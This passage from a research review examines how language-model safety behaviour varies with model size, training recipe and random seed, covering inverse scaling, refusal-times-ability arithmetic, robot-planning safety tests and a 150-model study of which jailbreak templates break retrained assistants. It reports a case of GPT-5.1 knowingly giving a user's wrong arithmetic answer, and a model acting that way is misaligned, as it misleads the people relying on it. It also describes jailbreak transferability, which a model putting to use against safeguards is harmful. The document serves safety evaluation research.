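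The prompt also affected the shape of the curve, so the same checkpoints could show inverse, U-shaped or ordinary scaling. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, Redefine became flat and the other three declining tasks became U-shaped. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on Modus Tollens was almost perfect at every size, and four other tasks improved steadily with size. Redefine was one of those four, but its curve rose partly because small models did worse than before.

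### Retesting the prize tasks in 2025

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, on nine of the eleven tasks and varied how long each model reasoned before answering. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens at every length, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The main exception was Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

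The high scores suggest that leading models had passed the third stage of the distractor account by 2025, at least on those tasks. But the experiment varied reasoning length instead of model size, so it cannot show whether performance would still follow a U-shape across the small, medium and large models of one recent family. Gema and colleagues also left out Sig Figs and Prompt Injection, the latter being the task most clearly relevant to security.

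### How two steady trends make one bend

The same reasoning applies to harmful answers. To give one, a model must be able to carry out the request and must not refuse it. If ability and refusal are independent across requests, then

harmful-answer rate = ability × (1 − refusal rate).

Suppose a family has four sizes with these invented values:

| Size | Ability | Refusal rate | Harmful-answer rate |
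|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Largest | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 |

Ability rises with each increase in model size and refusal never falls, yet the harmful-answer rate more than triples before dropping below its starting point. The rate falls when the share of requests the model does not refuse shrinks by a larger factor than ability grows. From the second size to the third, ability grows by half while that share shrinks by only a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40, so the rate rises. At the last step, ability is already near its maximum and the share shrinks by three quarters, so the rate falls.

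The smallest and largest models have almost the same score for opposite reasons. The smallest complies with half of all requests but usually lacks the skill to fulfil them, while the largest could fulfil nearly all of them but usually refuses. Fine-tuning that improved the small model's skills without changing its refusals would make it much more harmful.

It is a strong assumption that a model's refusals are independent of its ability to fulfil the requests. The model does less harm than the product predicts if it mainly refuses requests it could have fulfilled, and more if it mainly refuses requests that are beyond it anyway. These cases can't be distinguished from an overall harmful-answer rate, so the account needs evidence from tests that measure skill and disposition separately.

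### Skill and disposition measured separately

The most direct evidence comes from robot planning. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,279 tasks in which an ordinary instruction can be carried out safely or dangerously. In one, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a closed drawer is safe. A program, rather than a judge model, checks each plan against fixed rules.

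One study tested 23 models on the 1,044 hardest tasks and measured the share of plans that would achieve the goal (feasibility), the share that avoided danger, whether or not they would work (safety intention), and the share that did both (safety). Across the 18 open models, which ranged from 3B to 671B parameters, a tenfold increase in size was associated with increases of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility, 12.0 in safety and only 4.5 in safety intention.

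Larger models therefore produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. The same slopes imply that working but dangerous plans also rose, by 14.8 points per tenfold increase (26.8 minus 12.0). Safety would thus appear to improve with size if a score counted safe plans, but worsen if it counted dangerous ones. Neither trend reverses, because disposition barely changes among the open models and cannot outweigh the gain in skill.

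Some proprietary models had a stronger disposition to avoid danger. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, made feasible plans for 99.5% of tasks, and 81.4% of those plans were safe. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning on, made feasible plans for 99.3% of tasks, but only 56.7% of those plans were safe. Both models were close to the ceiling in planning skill, so disposition accounts for nearly all of the difference in safety, as in the last step of the calculation. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's size, so this comparison cannot show that size changed the disposition.

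Zhang and colleagues also tested whether multiplying feasibility by safety intention predicts the share of safe plans. Across all 23 models, it did so almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Some of that agreement is built in, which makes the result less impressive. A model that can hardly plan must have a share of safe plans near zero, and for a model that always plans successfully, that share is the same as its safety intention.

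The ten models in the middle provide the best test of the product of skill and disposition, which seems somewhat too high for them. In eight of them, 31% to 41% of feasible plans were safe, while the open models' safety intention ranged from 38% to 57%. Feasible plans were apparently a little more dangerous than plans in general. The product is still a good approximation, but skill and disposition were not fully independent. The study also compares models from many developers, so its slopes include differences in training recipe, and it measures attention to danger in harmless requests rather than refusal.

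Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) found in *Willing but Unable* that refusal and ability both rose with size across the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of a Qwen2.5 coding model. However, the 7B version refused 73% of the requests in one prompt set and only 5% in another, so the location of any peak would depend on the prompts.

Sycophancy might depend on skill in a similar way, if a model must be able to justify a wrong answer to go along with it. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026), a study separate from the 150-model experiment, gave OpenAI models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. On the 100 longest problems, GPT-3.5 never gave the user's answer and GPT-5.1 gave it eight times. On 500 easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave it far more often than GPT-5.1. Chang concludes that the weaker model can rationalise a wrong answer on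 easy problems but lacks the skill to do so on hard ones.

The change in ranking is probably real, since a difference of eight cases to none is unlikely to be chance. The explanation is more doubtful. Chang reports that in all eight cases GPT-5.1 worked out the correct answer, noted that the user was wrong, and then gave the user's answer anyway. This is not rationalisation, and it is hard to see why it would require more skill than GPT-3.5 had.

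The figures for GPT-3.5 on the easier problems also vary widely. The text gives 24% to 32%, but the main results table gives 68% and 87% for two other ways of prompting. The models come from different generations, so any difference in size comes with a difference in training.

### Opposite curves inside one average

A test that mixes easy and hard questions can hide a bend or create one. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the 14,042 questions of the general-knowledge test MMLU into ten groups by difficulty. They scored 56 models on each group with

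score = −(p − 1)²,

averaged over the questions, where p is the probability a model gives to the correct option among those offered. A perfect score is zero.

As training compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled each other at first, so the total score stayed flat until both groups began to improve. One of the hardest questions asks where heat does *not* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of 18% and gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the "not". This is the same problem as in the beagle example, although nobody designed this test to contain distractors.

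However, some of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo defined a question's difficulty by how badly models did on it before the total score began to rise. Very small models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, while medium-sized ones commit to one option. Selecting the questions with the worst average scores therefore tends to pick those on which the medium-sized models committed to a wrong option, so the group's scores fall with size. The largest models were not used in the selection, so their scores would tend to return towards normal, completing the U.

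A question from the easiest group, about the approximate share of Americans who supported the Social Security Act in 1935, adds to this suspicion. The answer is not common knowledge. Smaller models gave the four options average probabilities of 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%, in the order listed, and the first was correct. A bias towards the first option would explain these probabilities as well as knowledge of the 1930s would.

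The mix of prompts in a safety test can therefore change where the scaling curve bends. If blatant and disguised requests follow different curves, a benchmark with more disguised requests could have its worst score at a different model size, even with the same models.

### Truthfulness in Pythia

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) looked for a turning point in a model family trained on a common recipe. Amin compared scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, Amin divided the change in truthfulness by the change in reasoning. A negative ratio means truthfulness fell as reasoning improved.

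In Pythia, the ratio was negative at small sizes and turned positive at an estimated 3.5B parameters. The unwanted-imitation account predicts this pattern if small models learn popular misconceptions from their training text and larger ones then learn to tell those misconceptions from facts. The pattern could also explain why the original TruthfulQA study and Canale's Qwen2.5 experiment got different results, since they may have tested models on different sides of the turning point.

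The evidence for the turn within Pythia is weak. The 95% interval for the model size at which it occurs runs from 2.9B to 13.4B parameters, past the family's largest model at 12B. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between reasoning and truthfulness across all eight models from 70M to 12B. If truthfulness fell this consistently as reasoning improved, any recovery in the largest models must have been slight.

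Amin also found that the turning point varied between families, from 0.12B parameters for OPT to 1.7B for BLOOM and 7B for Falcon, though the study included only three Falcon models. Phi and Qwen3 showed no turn at the sizes tested, which Amin attributes to more carefully selected training data. Comparing families cannot separate the effect of data from other differences in how the models were built, as Amin acknowledges for the two Qwen generations. But if the turning point can differ nearly sixtyfold between families, parameter count alone is a poor guide to where a model lies on the curve.

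### When shorter answers reverse the ranking

A larger model can also do worse than a smaller one because it writes too much. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. On 115 of them (7.7%), models of up to 10B parameters did better on average than those of about 70B and above. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief, which for mathematics meant fewer than 50 words.

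Without the instruction, the small models were right 84.4% of the time and the large ones 40.2%. With it, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1, which cut the gap by two thirds. The large models overtook the small ones on two of the five benchmarks. The small models went from 13.1 points ahead to 7.7 points behind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 27.3 points ahead to 15.9 points behind on science questions from MMLU. On BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, the small models stayed ahead by about 24 points.

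The two reversals involve few problems, 13 from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. Hakim also chose all 115 problems because small models had done better on them, and chose the large models partly because they tend to overthink, so he treats the two-thirds reduction as an upper bound. The gain of 26 points across all the problems is stronger evidence that a size ranking can depend on answer length, at least for selected problems.

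None of these are safety tests, but the same mechanism could operate in one. A judge that looks for harmful content anywhere in an answer has more text to search when the answer is long. If larger models write longer answers, limiting answer length could lower their harmful-answer rates more than those of small models. This would be easy to check on existing checkpoints.

### Repeated reversals

The two-trend account best explains a smooth curve with one bend. In the worked example, the product of ability and compliance can have only one peak because ability grows by a smaller proportion at each step and compliance falls by a larger one. When those conditions don't hold, two rising trends can produce a zigzag. If ability across four sizes is 0.20, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.95, and refusal is 0.20, 0.22, 0.60 and 0.62, the harmful-answer rate is 0.16, 0.47, 0.25 and 0.36. This zigzag occurs only because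 ability and refusal jump at different sizes, and the account doesn't explain those jumps. A change of recipe or an unusual training run could cause them.

In real model families, the pattern is often closer to a zigzag. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models that read images, from four families, on eight benchmarks divided into narrow subtasks. They counted a reversal when a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family by at least five questions on a subtask with at least 20 questions. They found 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons. The reversals occurred in 171 combinations of family and subtask, and in 87% of those, accuracy both rose and fell as model size increased, instead of falling steadily.

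Some subtasks had reversals in several families, as the two-trend account predicts. Thirteen had them in at least three of the four families, and a test of spatial reasoning across several views had them in all four. On a jigsaw test, Qwen3-VL fell from 84.0% at 4B to about 62% at 32B, and Molmo 2 fell from 79.3% at 4B to 58.7% at 8B. Something about these tasks probably makes them harder for larger models. Asking the models to reason step by step removed many of the reversals but left 96 of the 375 above the threshold, so the direct-answer format accounts for only part of them.

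However, a shared difficulty need not produce a turning point at the same model size. In mechanics of materials, the eight sizes of InternVL3.5 scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%, in order of size. The scores change direction three times, whereas learning a distractor and then overcoming it would produce at most one dip.

Much of this zigzag may be noise. All eight percentages are multiples of one twenty-ninth, so the subtask probably has 29 questions, and a score near 50% on so few questions has a standard error of about nine points. The fall from 48.3% to 31.0% could easily be chance. The final drop, from 62.1% to 27.6%, is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. But the largest model differs from the 38B model before it in architecture as well as size, because only the largest is a mixture of experts.

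The ranker experiments do not have this sampling problem, and they are even harder to reconcile with one curve shape shared across model families. Two opposing trends could explain Gemma 3's single peak under the two-document attack. To also explain Qwen3's sharp drop and later jump, those trends would have to act at different sizes and in a different order. They would also have to produce another curve when the same models ranked four documents.

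Differences in training recipe may explain why a smooth relationship between size and safety can look erratic. If data selection and other training choices move the turning point, as Amin's comparison of families suggests, each recipe has its own curve, and neighbouring sizes in a released family with several recipes may sit on different curves. A jump between curves would then look like a reversal caused by size, even if safety changed smoothly under each recipe. Saxena and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of parameter count from that of recipe differences with their data, and they propose training several sizes on one fully published recipe.

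## Underspecification: what training leaves undetermined

Safety behaviour can also vary erratically across sizes when every size is trained with the same recipe, because a recipe may not fully determine how the finished model behaves. Training favours models that do well on the training data, and many different models can do equally well. Chance affects which of them a run produces, and they may behave differently on inputs that the data did not cover.

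### Many models with the same test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out this problem, which they call underspecification. Suppose a developer trains on examples from a distribution P and measures a model f by its risk,

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)],

which is the average error on an input X from P with the correct label Y. The developer estimates the risk on held-out examples from the same distribution. Let F* be the set of models that the training procedure could produce with a risk close to the lowest possible. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many distinct models. This does no harm if they all behave alike in use. If they differ on inputs unlike those in P, the held-out test can't identify the better ones, and arbitrary choices such as the seed decide which model the developer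 gets.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. If β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. Two invented pairs of values, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2, both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second.

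An older explanation for failures after deployment is that the training data contain a misleading signal. In some photographs of skin lesions, for instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, so a model had to rely on the ink to get the best possible score. If this explanation is right, every model trained on such data should fail in the same way. Underspecification predicts that models that differ only in their random seed will fail differently, so retraining with new seeds can distinguish the two explanations.

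### Fifty image classifiers and a hundred language models

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models in several fields. In image recognition, they trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between runs. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened copies, so the variation depended on the kind of damage. A classifier's accuracy on clean photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, so a developer could not have found the most robust model by picking the one that was most accurate on clean photographs.

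The language experiment used BERT, a Google model from 2018. The team pretrained it five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the held-out test.

The team then tested them on sentences that mention an occupation and contain a pronoun, where the wording alone settles whom the pronoun refers to. A model that relies on stereotypes will still link "she" more readily to occupations with more women. The correlation between a model's preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models. An earlier study had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across entirely different types of model. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so the pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed.

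### Earlier and later work on BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found an even larger spread. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test.

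A second test used sentence pairs on which a crude rule fails. Under this rule, the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, but on pairs with passive sentences no run scored above 4%. Training had left performance on the swapped pairs undetermined but pushed every run towards the same error on the passive ones.

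McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different parameter values that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. Researchers sorted the 100 models into those that had learned some syntax and those that used the crude rule. They found the two groups in separate basins, which are regions of parameter values with a barrier of higher error between them.

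Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated pretraining 25 times. Accuracy on a pronoun test was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, while the correlation with occupational gender statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They distinguish claims about a single checkpoint from claims about the procedure that produced it. Continued training on text with swapped pronouns, for instance, lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, but the ranges of the two groups overlapped, so a researcher with only one checkpoint of each kind could easily have seen no improvement.

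### Why refusals may be especially exposed

Refusal may be underspecified. A developer may pretrain a model on trillions of tokens but teach it to refuse with far fewer examples, which can cover only some of the ways an attacker might disguise a harmful request. In Canale's experiments, a few hundred examples were often enough to correct sycophancy. If so few examples can establish a behaviour, they probably leave much of it undetermined. A model could extend refusal to unfamiliar prompts in many ways that fit the same safety data, and attackers look for prompts that the data do not cover.

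This is an inference, since none of the experiments with BERT or image classifiers tested refusals, but some evidence supports it. *aiXamine* concludes that safety training makes models refuse more in the scenarios it targets but that the improvement does not carry over well to others. Howe and colleagues likewise found that protection depended on how closely the training attack resembled the test attack. Poor generalisation alone does not show that runs will differ, because every run could fail on the same prompts. More direct evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who found that models with the same data and safety training broke on noticeably different jailbreaks after a new pretraining run.

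Other evidence suggests that training determines much of a model's behaviour. Chang and colleagues' models all tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to comply when the strongest templates were used. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) repeated the safety fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B with three seeds and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on the prompt template. This dependence averaged 23.8 points across the seeds, with a spread of only 2.4. But all three runs started from the same base model, so the experiment didn't test the effect of pretraining.

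Some behaviours of the same model can also vary more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs that fine-tuned a 35B model to reason in Greek. The three resulting models always reasoned in Greek, but the share of responses missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Refusals may show a similar difference, with refusals of blatant requests staying stable while refusals of disguised ones vary.

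### Two groups of outcomes at one size

Chance variation could produce only small irregularities, but it produces large jumps when runs of one size fall into two groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on several tasks. Zhao and colleagues propose that some runs learn the skill and others do not, and that the share of successful runs changes gradually with size. They were responding to a dispute over why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. One side holds that a certain size unlocks the ability, and the other that pass-or-fail scoring makes gradual progress look sudden.

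They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one high and one low. As the models grew, the most common result jumped abruptly, but the average and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was a real threshold at three layers (or at two attention heads per layer, when they varied width instead). No run succeeded below that size, and the high cluster appeared abruptly there, though most runs still failed.

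A second task was to count upwards from one number to another. The models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. The team trained 250 seeds per size and drew a separate curve across model sizes for each seed number. The curve for seed 93 jumped suddenly, while the one for seed 205 was almost straight. Using the same seed number does not link runs at different sizes, because the networks have different parameters to initialise. Each curve therefore shows one random run per size, which is also what a released model family provides.

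Average accuracy on counting also followed a U shape, falling and then recovering as the networks became wider. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, however, the average rose throughout. The dip occurred because runs were less likely to succeed at medium widths. The distractor account instead explains a U shape by two opposing trends, and with only a few runs per size, researchers could not tell the two explanations apart.

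The two groups remained when the team measured the model's loss on the worst-predicted token of each correct answer. This loss changes smoothly as a model improves, so the groups are not just a product of pass-or-fail scoring.

To test larger models without repeating their pretraining, the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs at 0.5B split into one group that scored near 0% on MMLU and another that scored about 25% or above. At 1.5B, every run scored roughly 25% or more. (The paper reports 80 runs at 1.5B in one place and 20 in another.) Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to give a valid answer.

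Size had the opposite effect in a grammar experiment with 80 seeds, where the larger models differed more from one another. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. On sentences that distinguish the two rules, three-layer models applied neither consistently and clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer models consistently applied the correct rule and scored 100%, but some consistently applied the simpler one and scored 0%.

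None of these tasks involves harmful requests, and most of the models are tiny. It is unknown whether safety scores also fall into two groups. Qwen3's success rates in the two-document ranker attack are all either below 10% or above 75%, which may reflect two groups, but there is only one checkpoint per size.

### Three sizes and one run of each

Suppose a family has a small, a medium and a large model, each scored by the percentage of attacks it withstands. Training runs at each size fall into a low group or a high group. Runs in the low group score 20 at every size. Runs in the high group score 70 for the small model, 80 for the medium and 90 for the large, and the chances of landing in that group are 30%, 50% and 70% respectively. The average score over many runs therefore rises with size, from 35 to 50 to 69. A developer who trains each size once will get one of eight combinations of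 scores.

| Small, medium, large | Probability | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 80, 90 | 10.5% | Smooth improvement |
| 20, 20, 90 | 24.5% | Sudden improvement at the largest size |
| 20, 80, 90 | 24.5% | Sudden improvement at the medium size |
| 20, 20, 20 | 10.5% | No effect of size |
| 20, 80, 20 | 10.5% | Peak in the middle |
| 70, 20, 90 | 10.5% | Dip in the middle |
| 70, 80, 20 | 4.5% | Improvement, then collapse |
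| 70, 20, 20 | 4.5% | Larger models are worse |

The line changes direction in 25.5% of cases, and in 30% a larger model does much worse than the next smaller one. This happens even though the recipe is the same at every size, the measurements are exact, and larger models always have a better chance of success. A single-run curve would be reliable only if the chance of success were close to 0% or 100% at every size, or if the two groups had similar scores.

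### Whether larger models converge

One objection is that these differences should fade as models grow. Language models are all trained to predict the same kind of text, and any that predicted it perfectly would assign the same probabilities. Larger models come closer to doing so.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. They calculated the divergence between the models' predictions on 4,662 tokens of text, using the same formula as in distillation. Between about 250 and 2,000 training steps, the models got better at predicting text but became less like one another. After that, the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

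This supports the objection for ordinary text, at least up to 410M parameters. But while predictions of common words and grammatical words converged well, predictions of rare tokens ended further apart than before training. Adversarial prompts are deliberately unusual, so they may resemble the rare tokens more than the average ones. Fehlauer and colleagues also tested only base models, and safety training could add further differences.

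In *PolyPythias*, average accuracy was mostly stable across the ten runs at each size, but agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The only two outliers were both at 410M, the largest size, and both had spikes in error during training. Larger models may therefore be more alike when training goes well but still have occasional bad runs.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases and found that performance varied much more between runs of the larger model. After removing sampling noise, the standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Size alone may not explain this difference, because other researchers had traced the larger BERT's instability partly to its fine-tuning settings and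 proposed remedies such as longer training with a smaller learning rate.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model with far more pretraining data. Across 30 fine-tuning runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.8 points on pixelated photographs, compared with 2.4 for ResNet-50, but 1.9 points on low-contrast photographs, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50.

Results from more recent language models are also mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3B models trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the order of the data fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3B runs averaged between 54.0% and 54.5%, but their scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. For the 35B model that reasoned in Greek, changing the seed made more difference than any data or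 recipe change its developers tried.

The two-group account offers a reason for these mixed results. If a share p of runs succeeds and the groups are a distance d apart, the variance between runs is

d² × p(1 − p),

which is largest when half the runs succeed. As size raises p from near 0 to near 1, variance first grows and then shrinks. An increase in size could therefore make one behaviour more predictable and another less so, depending on how likely a model of that size is to learn each one.

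### Real differences and noisy tests

Underspecification refers to real differences between models, but models of equal quality can also score differently on the same test. Jordan showed this by training a small image classifier 60,000 times. Test accuracy differed by more than one percentage point between the best and worst runs. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so their apparent advantage was almost entirely luck.

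He also derived an estimate of the real variance between runs:

real variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [V − (V₁ + … + Vₙ)/n²].

V is the variance between runs in the error rate on n examples, and Vᵢ is the variance in errors on example i alone. The subtracted term is the variance that would appear if each run's errors on different examples were independent. For the small classifier, this correction reduced the measured standard deviation from 0.15 points to 0.03.

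The real differences were much larger on unfamiliar inputs. Among 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues, but 0.257 points is far smaller than the variation in McCoy and colleagues' grammar test, so unfamiliar inputs do not always produce large differences.

D'Amour and colleagues made similar checks and found that sampling noise could explain some of their differences. Ten identically trained models for diagnosing skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than on the whole test set. Noise could easily explain the extra variation for one type, with 437 images (p = 0.29), but was a less likely explanation for another, with 798 images (p = 0.03).

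The gender-bias results are open to a similar doubt. *PolyPythias* also found large variation between seeds on bias tests but attributed it to small, unreliable benchmarks. Results in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment clustered by pretraining run, but this does not rule out that explanation, because models from one run could share errors on the particular occupations tested. Testing the same checkpoints on new occupations would show whether the differences generalise.

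Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty when comparing two training procedures. It repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test items, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. They used it to test whether pretraining on pronoun-swapped text from the start reduces gender bias more than adding such text at the end. With 25 seeds for each method, the average correlations were 0.19 and 0.26, respectively. The difference looked convincing when they resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005) and borderline when they resampled only the 60 occupations (p = 0.053). When they resampled both, it was not statistically significant (p = 0.132).

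## Retraining a model of the same size

Nobody outside Google can train a second Gemma 3 27B to see whether it would score like the first. But small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly, and several research groups have measured how much safety behaviour changes when they retrain a model of the same size.

### 150 models of one billion parameters

Chang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 150 assistants. Their 75 base models come from DataDecide, a public collection that includes three 1B pretraining runs on each of 25 corpora, mostly web text that differs in source and filtering. They made two assistants from each base model by running the same safety training twice.

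Each assistant answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million answers across all assistants. WildGuard, a model that classifies answers, labelled each one as a refusal or not. Every assistant therefore has a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. The profile shows how often an assistant fails to refuse on average and which prompts it fails on. Two assistants can have the same average but fail on very different prompts.

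To compare patterns, the team calculated the correlation r between the profiles of two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that their rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. But each rate comes from only 20 random answers, so even two identical models would fall short of 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how well each model agrees with itself. They split a model's answers to each prompt into two halves of ten and calculated the correlation h between the halves. The model's reliability for all 20 answers is then

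ρ = 2h / (1 + h),

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

r / √(ρₐ × ρ_b).

In one group of twelve models, for instance, reliability was close to 0.945. The correction raised the correlation between models with the same base from 0.930 to 0.984, and the correlation between models from different pretraining runs on the same data from 0.767 to 0.811. It therefore removes the noise from sampling answers without hiding the difference between the two kinds of pair.

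### Which prompts break a model

The averages over all 25 corpora were almost the same as in that group.

| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model, with a new post-training seed | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The same pretraining data, with a new pretraining run | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

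A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three rows were in the same order for every corpus. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data, at least among corpora this similar.

Two runs have less in common than even a correlation of 0.811 suggests. Some jailbreak templates work on nearly every model and some requests are easy for nearly every model to refuse, which makes any two profiles look alike. The team estimated the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request for the 1,212 prompts where this was possible, and subtracted both. The gap between models with the same base and models from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

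The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model with the same base in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% when the other model came from a new pretraining run. Many templates are nearly tied, so a change in first place may mean little. The team therefore also looked at pairs of templates where one led the other by 10 to 20 percentage points. The order reversed in 2.2% of cases on a model with the same base and in 25.3% on a model from a new run. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases after a new run.

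These reversals matter for tests that use a single kind of attack, such as the ranker experiments, where Qwen3's results jumped up and down with size. A second pretraining run at any of those sizes might have produced a model with a different weakness. An average over many templates is less affected by these chance differences, because a model that is unusually weak against one template may be unusually strong against another.

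The prompts that break a model most often carry over fairly well to a retrained one. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. Models from a new training run on the same data broke only about 7% less often than the first model. A developer who collects successful jailbreaks from one checkpoint will therefore find most of them useful on the next, even if their ranking changes.

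The pattern is also distinctive enough to identify a run. The team took one assistant from each of the 75 base models and tried to find its match among the other 75 assistants using only correlation. They succeeded every time, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough for 98% accuracy. When the base model was unfamiliar, the same method correctly identified its pretraining data for 24 of 50 assistants.

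Two checks make it less likely that the result depends on one set-up. Replacing the safety examples with others from five public sources left the gap between the two kinds of pair almost unchanged (0.178, compared with 0.175). The gap was also similar in smaller models trained on the main corpus (0.204 for 150M and 0.211 for 300M, compared with 0.171 for 1B). The comparison across sizes is less exact, because some of the smaller models' runs were part of longer training schedules and may have had a different learning rate at the checkpoint used.

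Older work on BERT had found the opposite. According to Chang and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2021 that a new fine-tuning seed changed BERT's predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. This may be because fine-tuning BERT for a task normally adds an output layer with random starting weights, whereas the post-training seed in the 150-model experiment changed only the order of the examples.

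### How often a model breaks

The pretraining data matters more for the average rate, where it accounts for 49% of the variation between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. Better data can therefore make a model safer on average without determining which jailbreaks still work.

However, training one model per corpus is a poor way to tell which corpus is better. Chang and colleagues compared every pair of corpora using one model from each, then checked the order against the averages of all six models per corpus. The single models gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons. The true figure may be slightly higher, because each average included the single model being checked against it.

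A single model's rate estimates its corpus's average with a standard error of 3.44 points. The averages of the 25 corpora have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so random variation from training is about as large as the differences between corpora. If larger models vary as much, the same error applies when a developer compares two sizes using one model of each.

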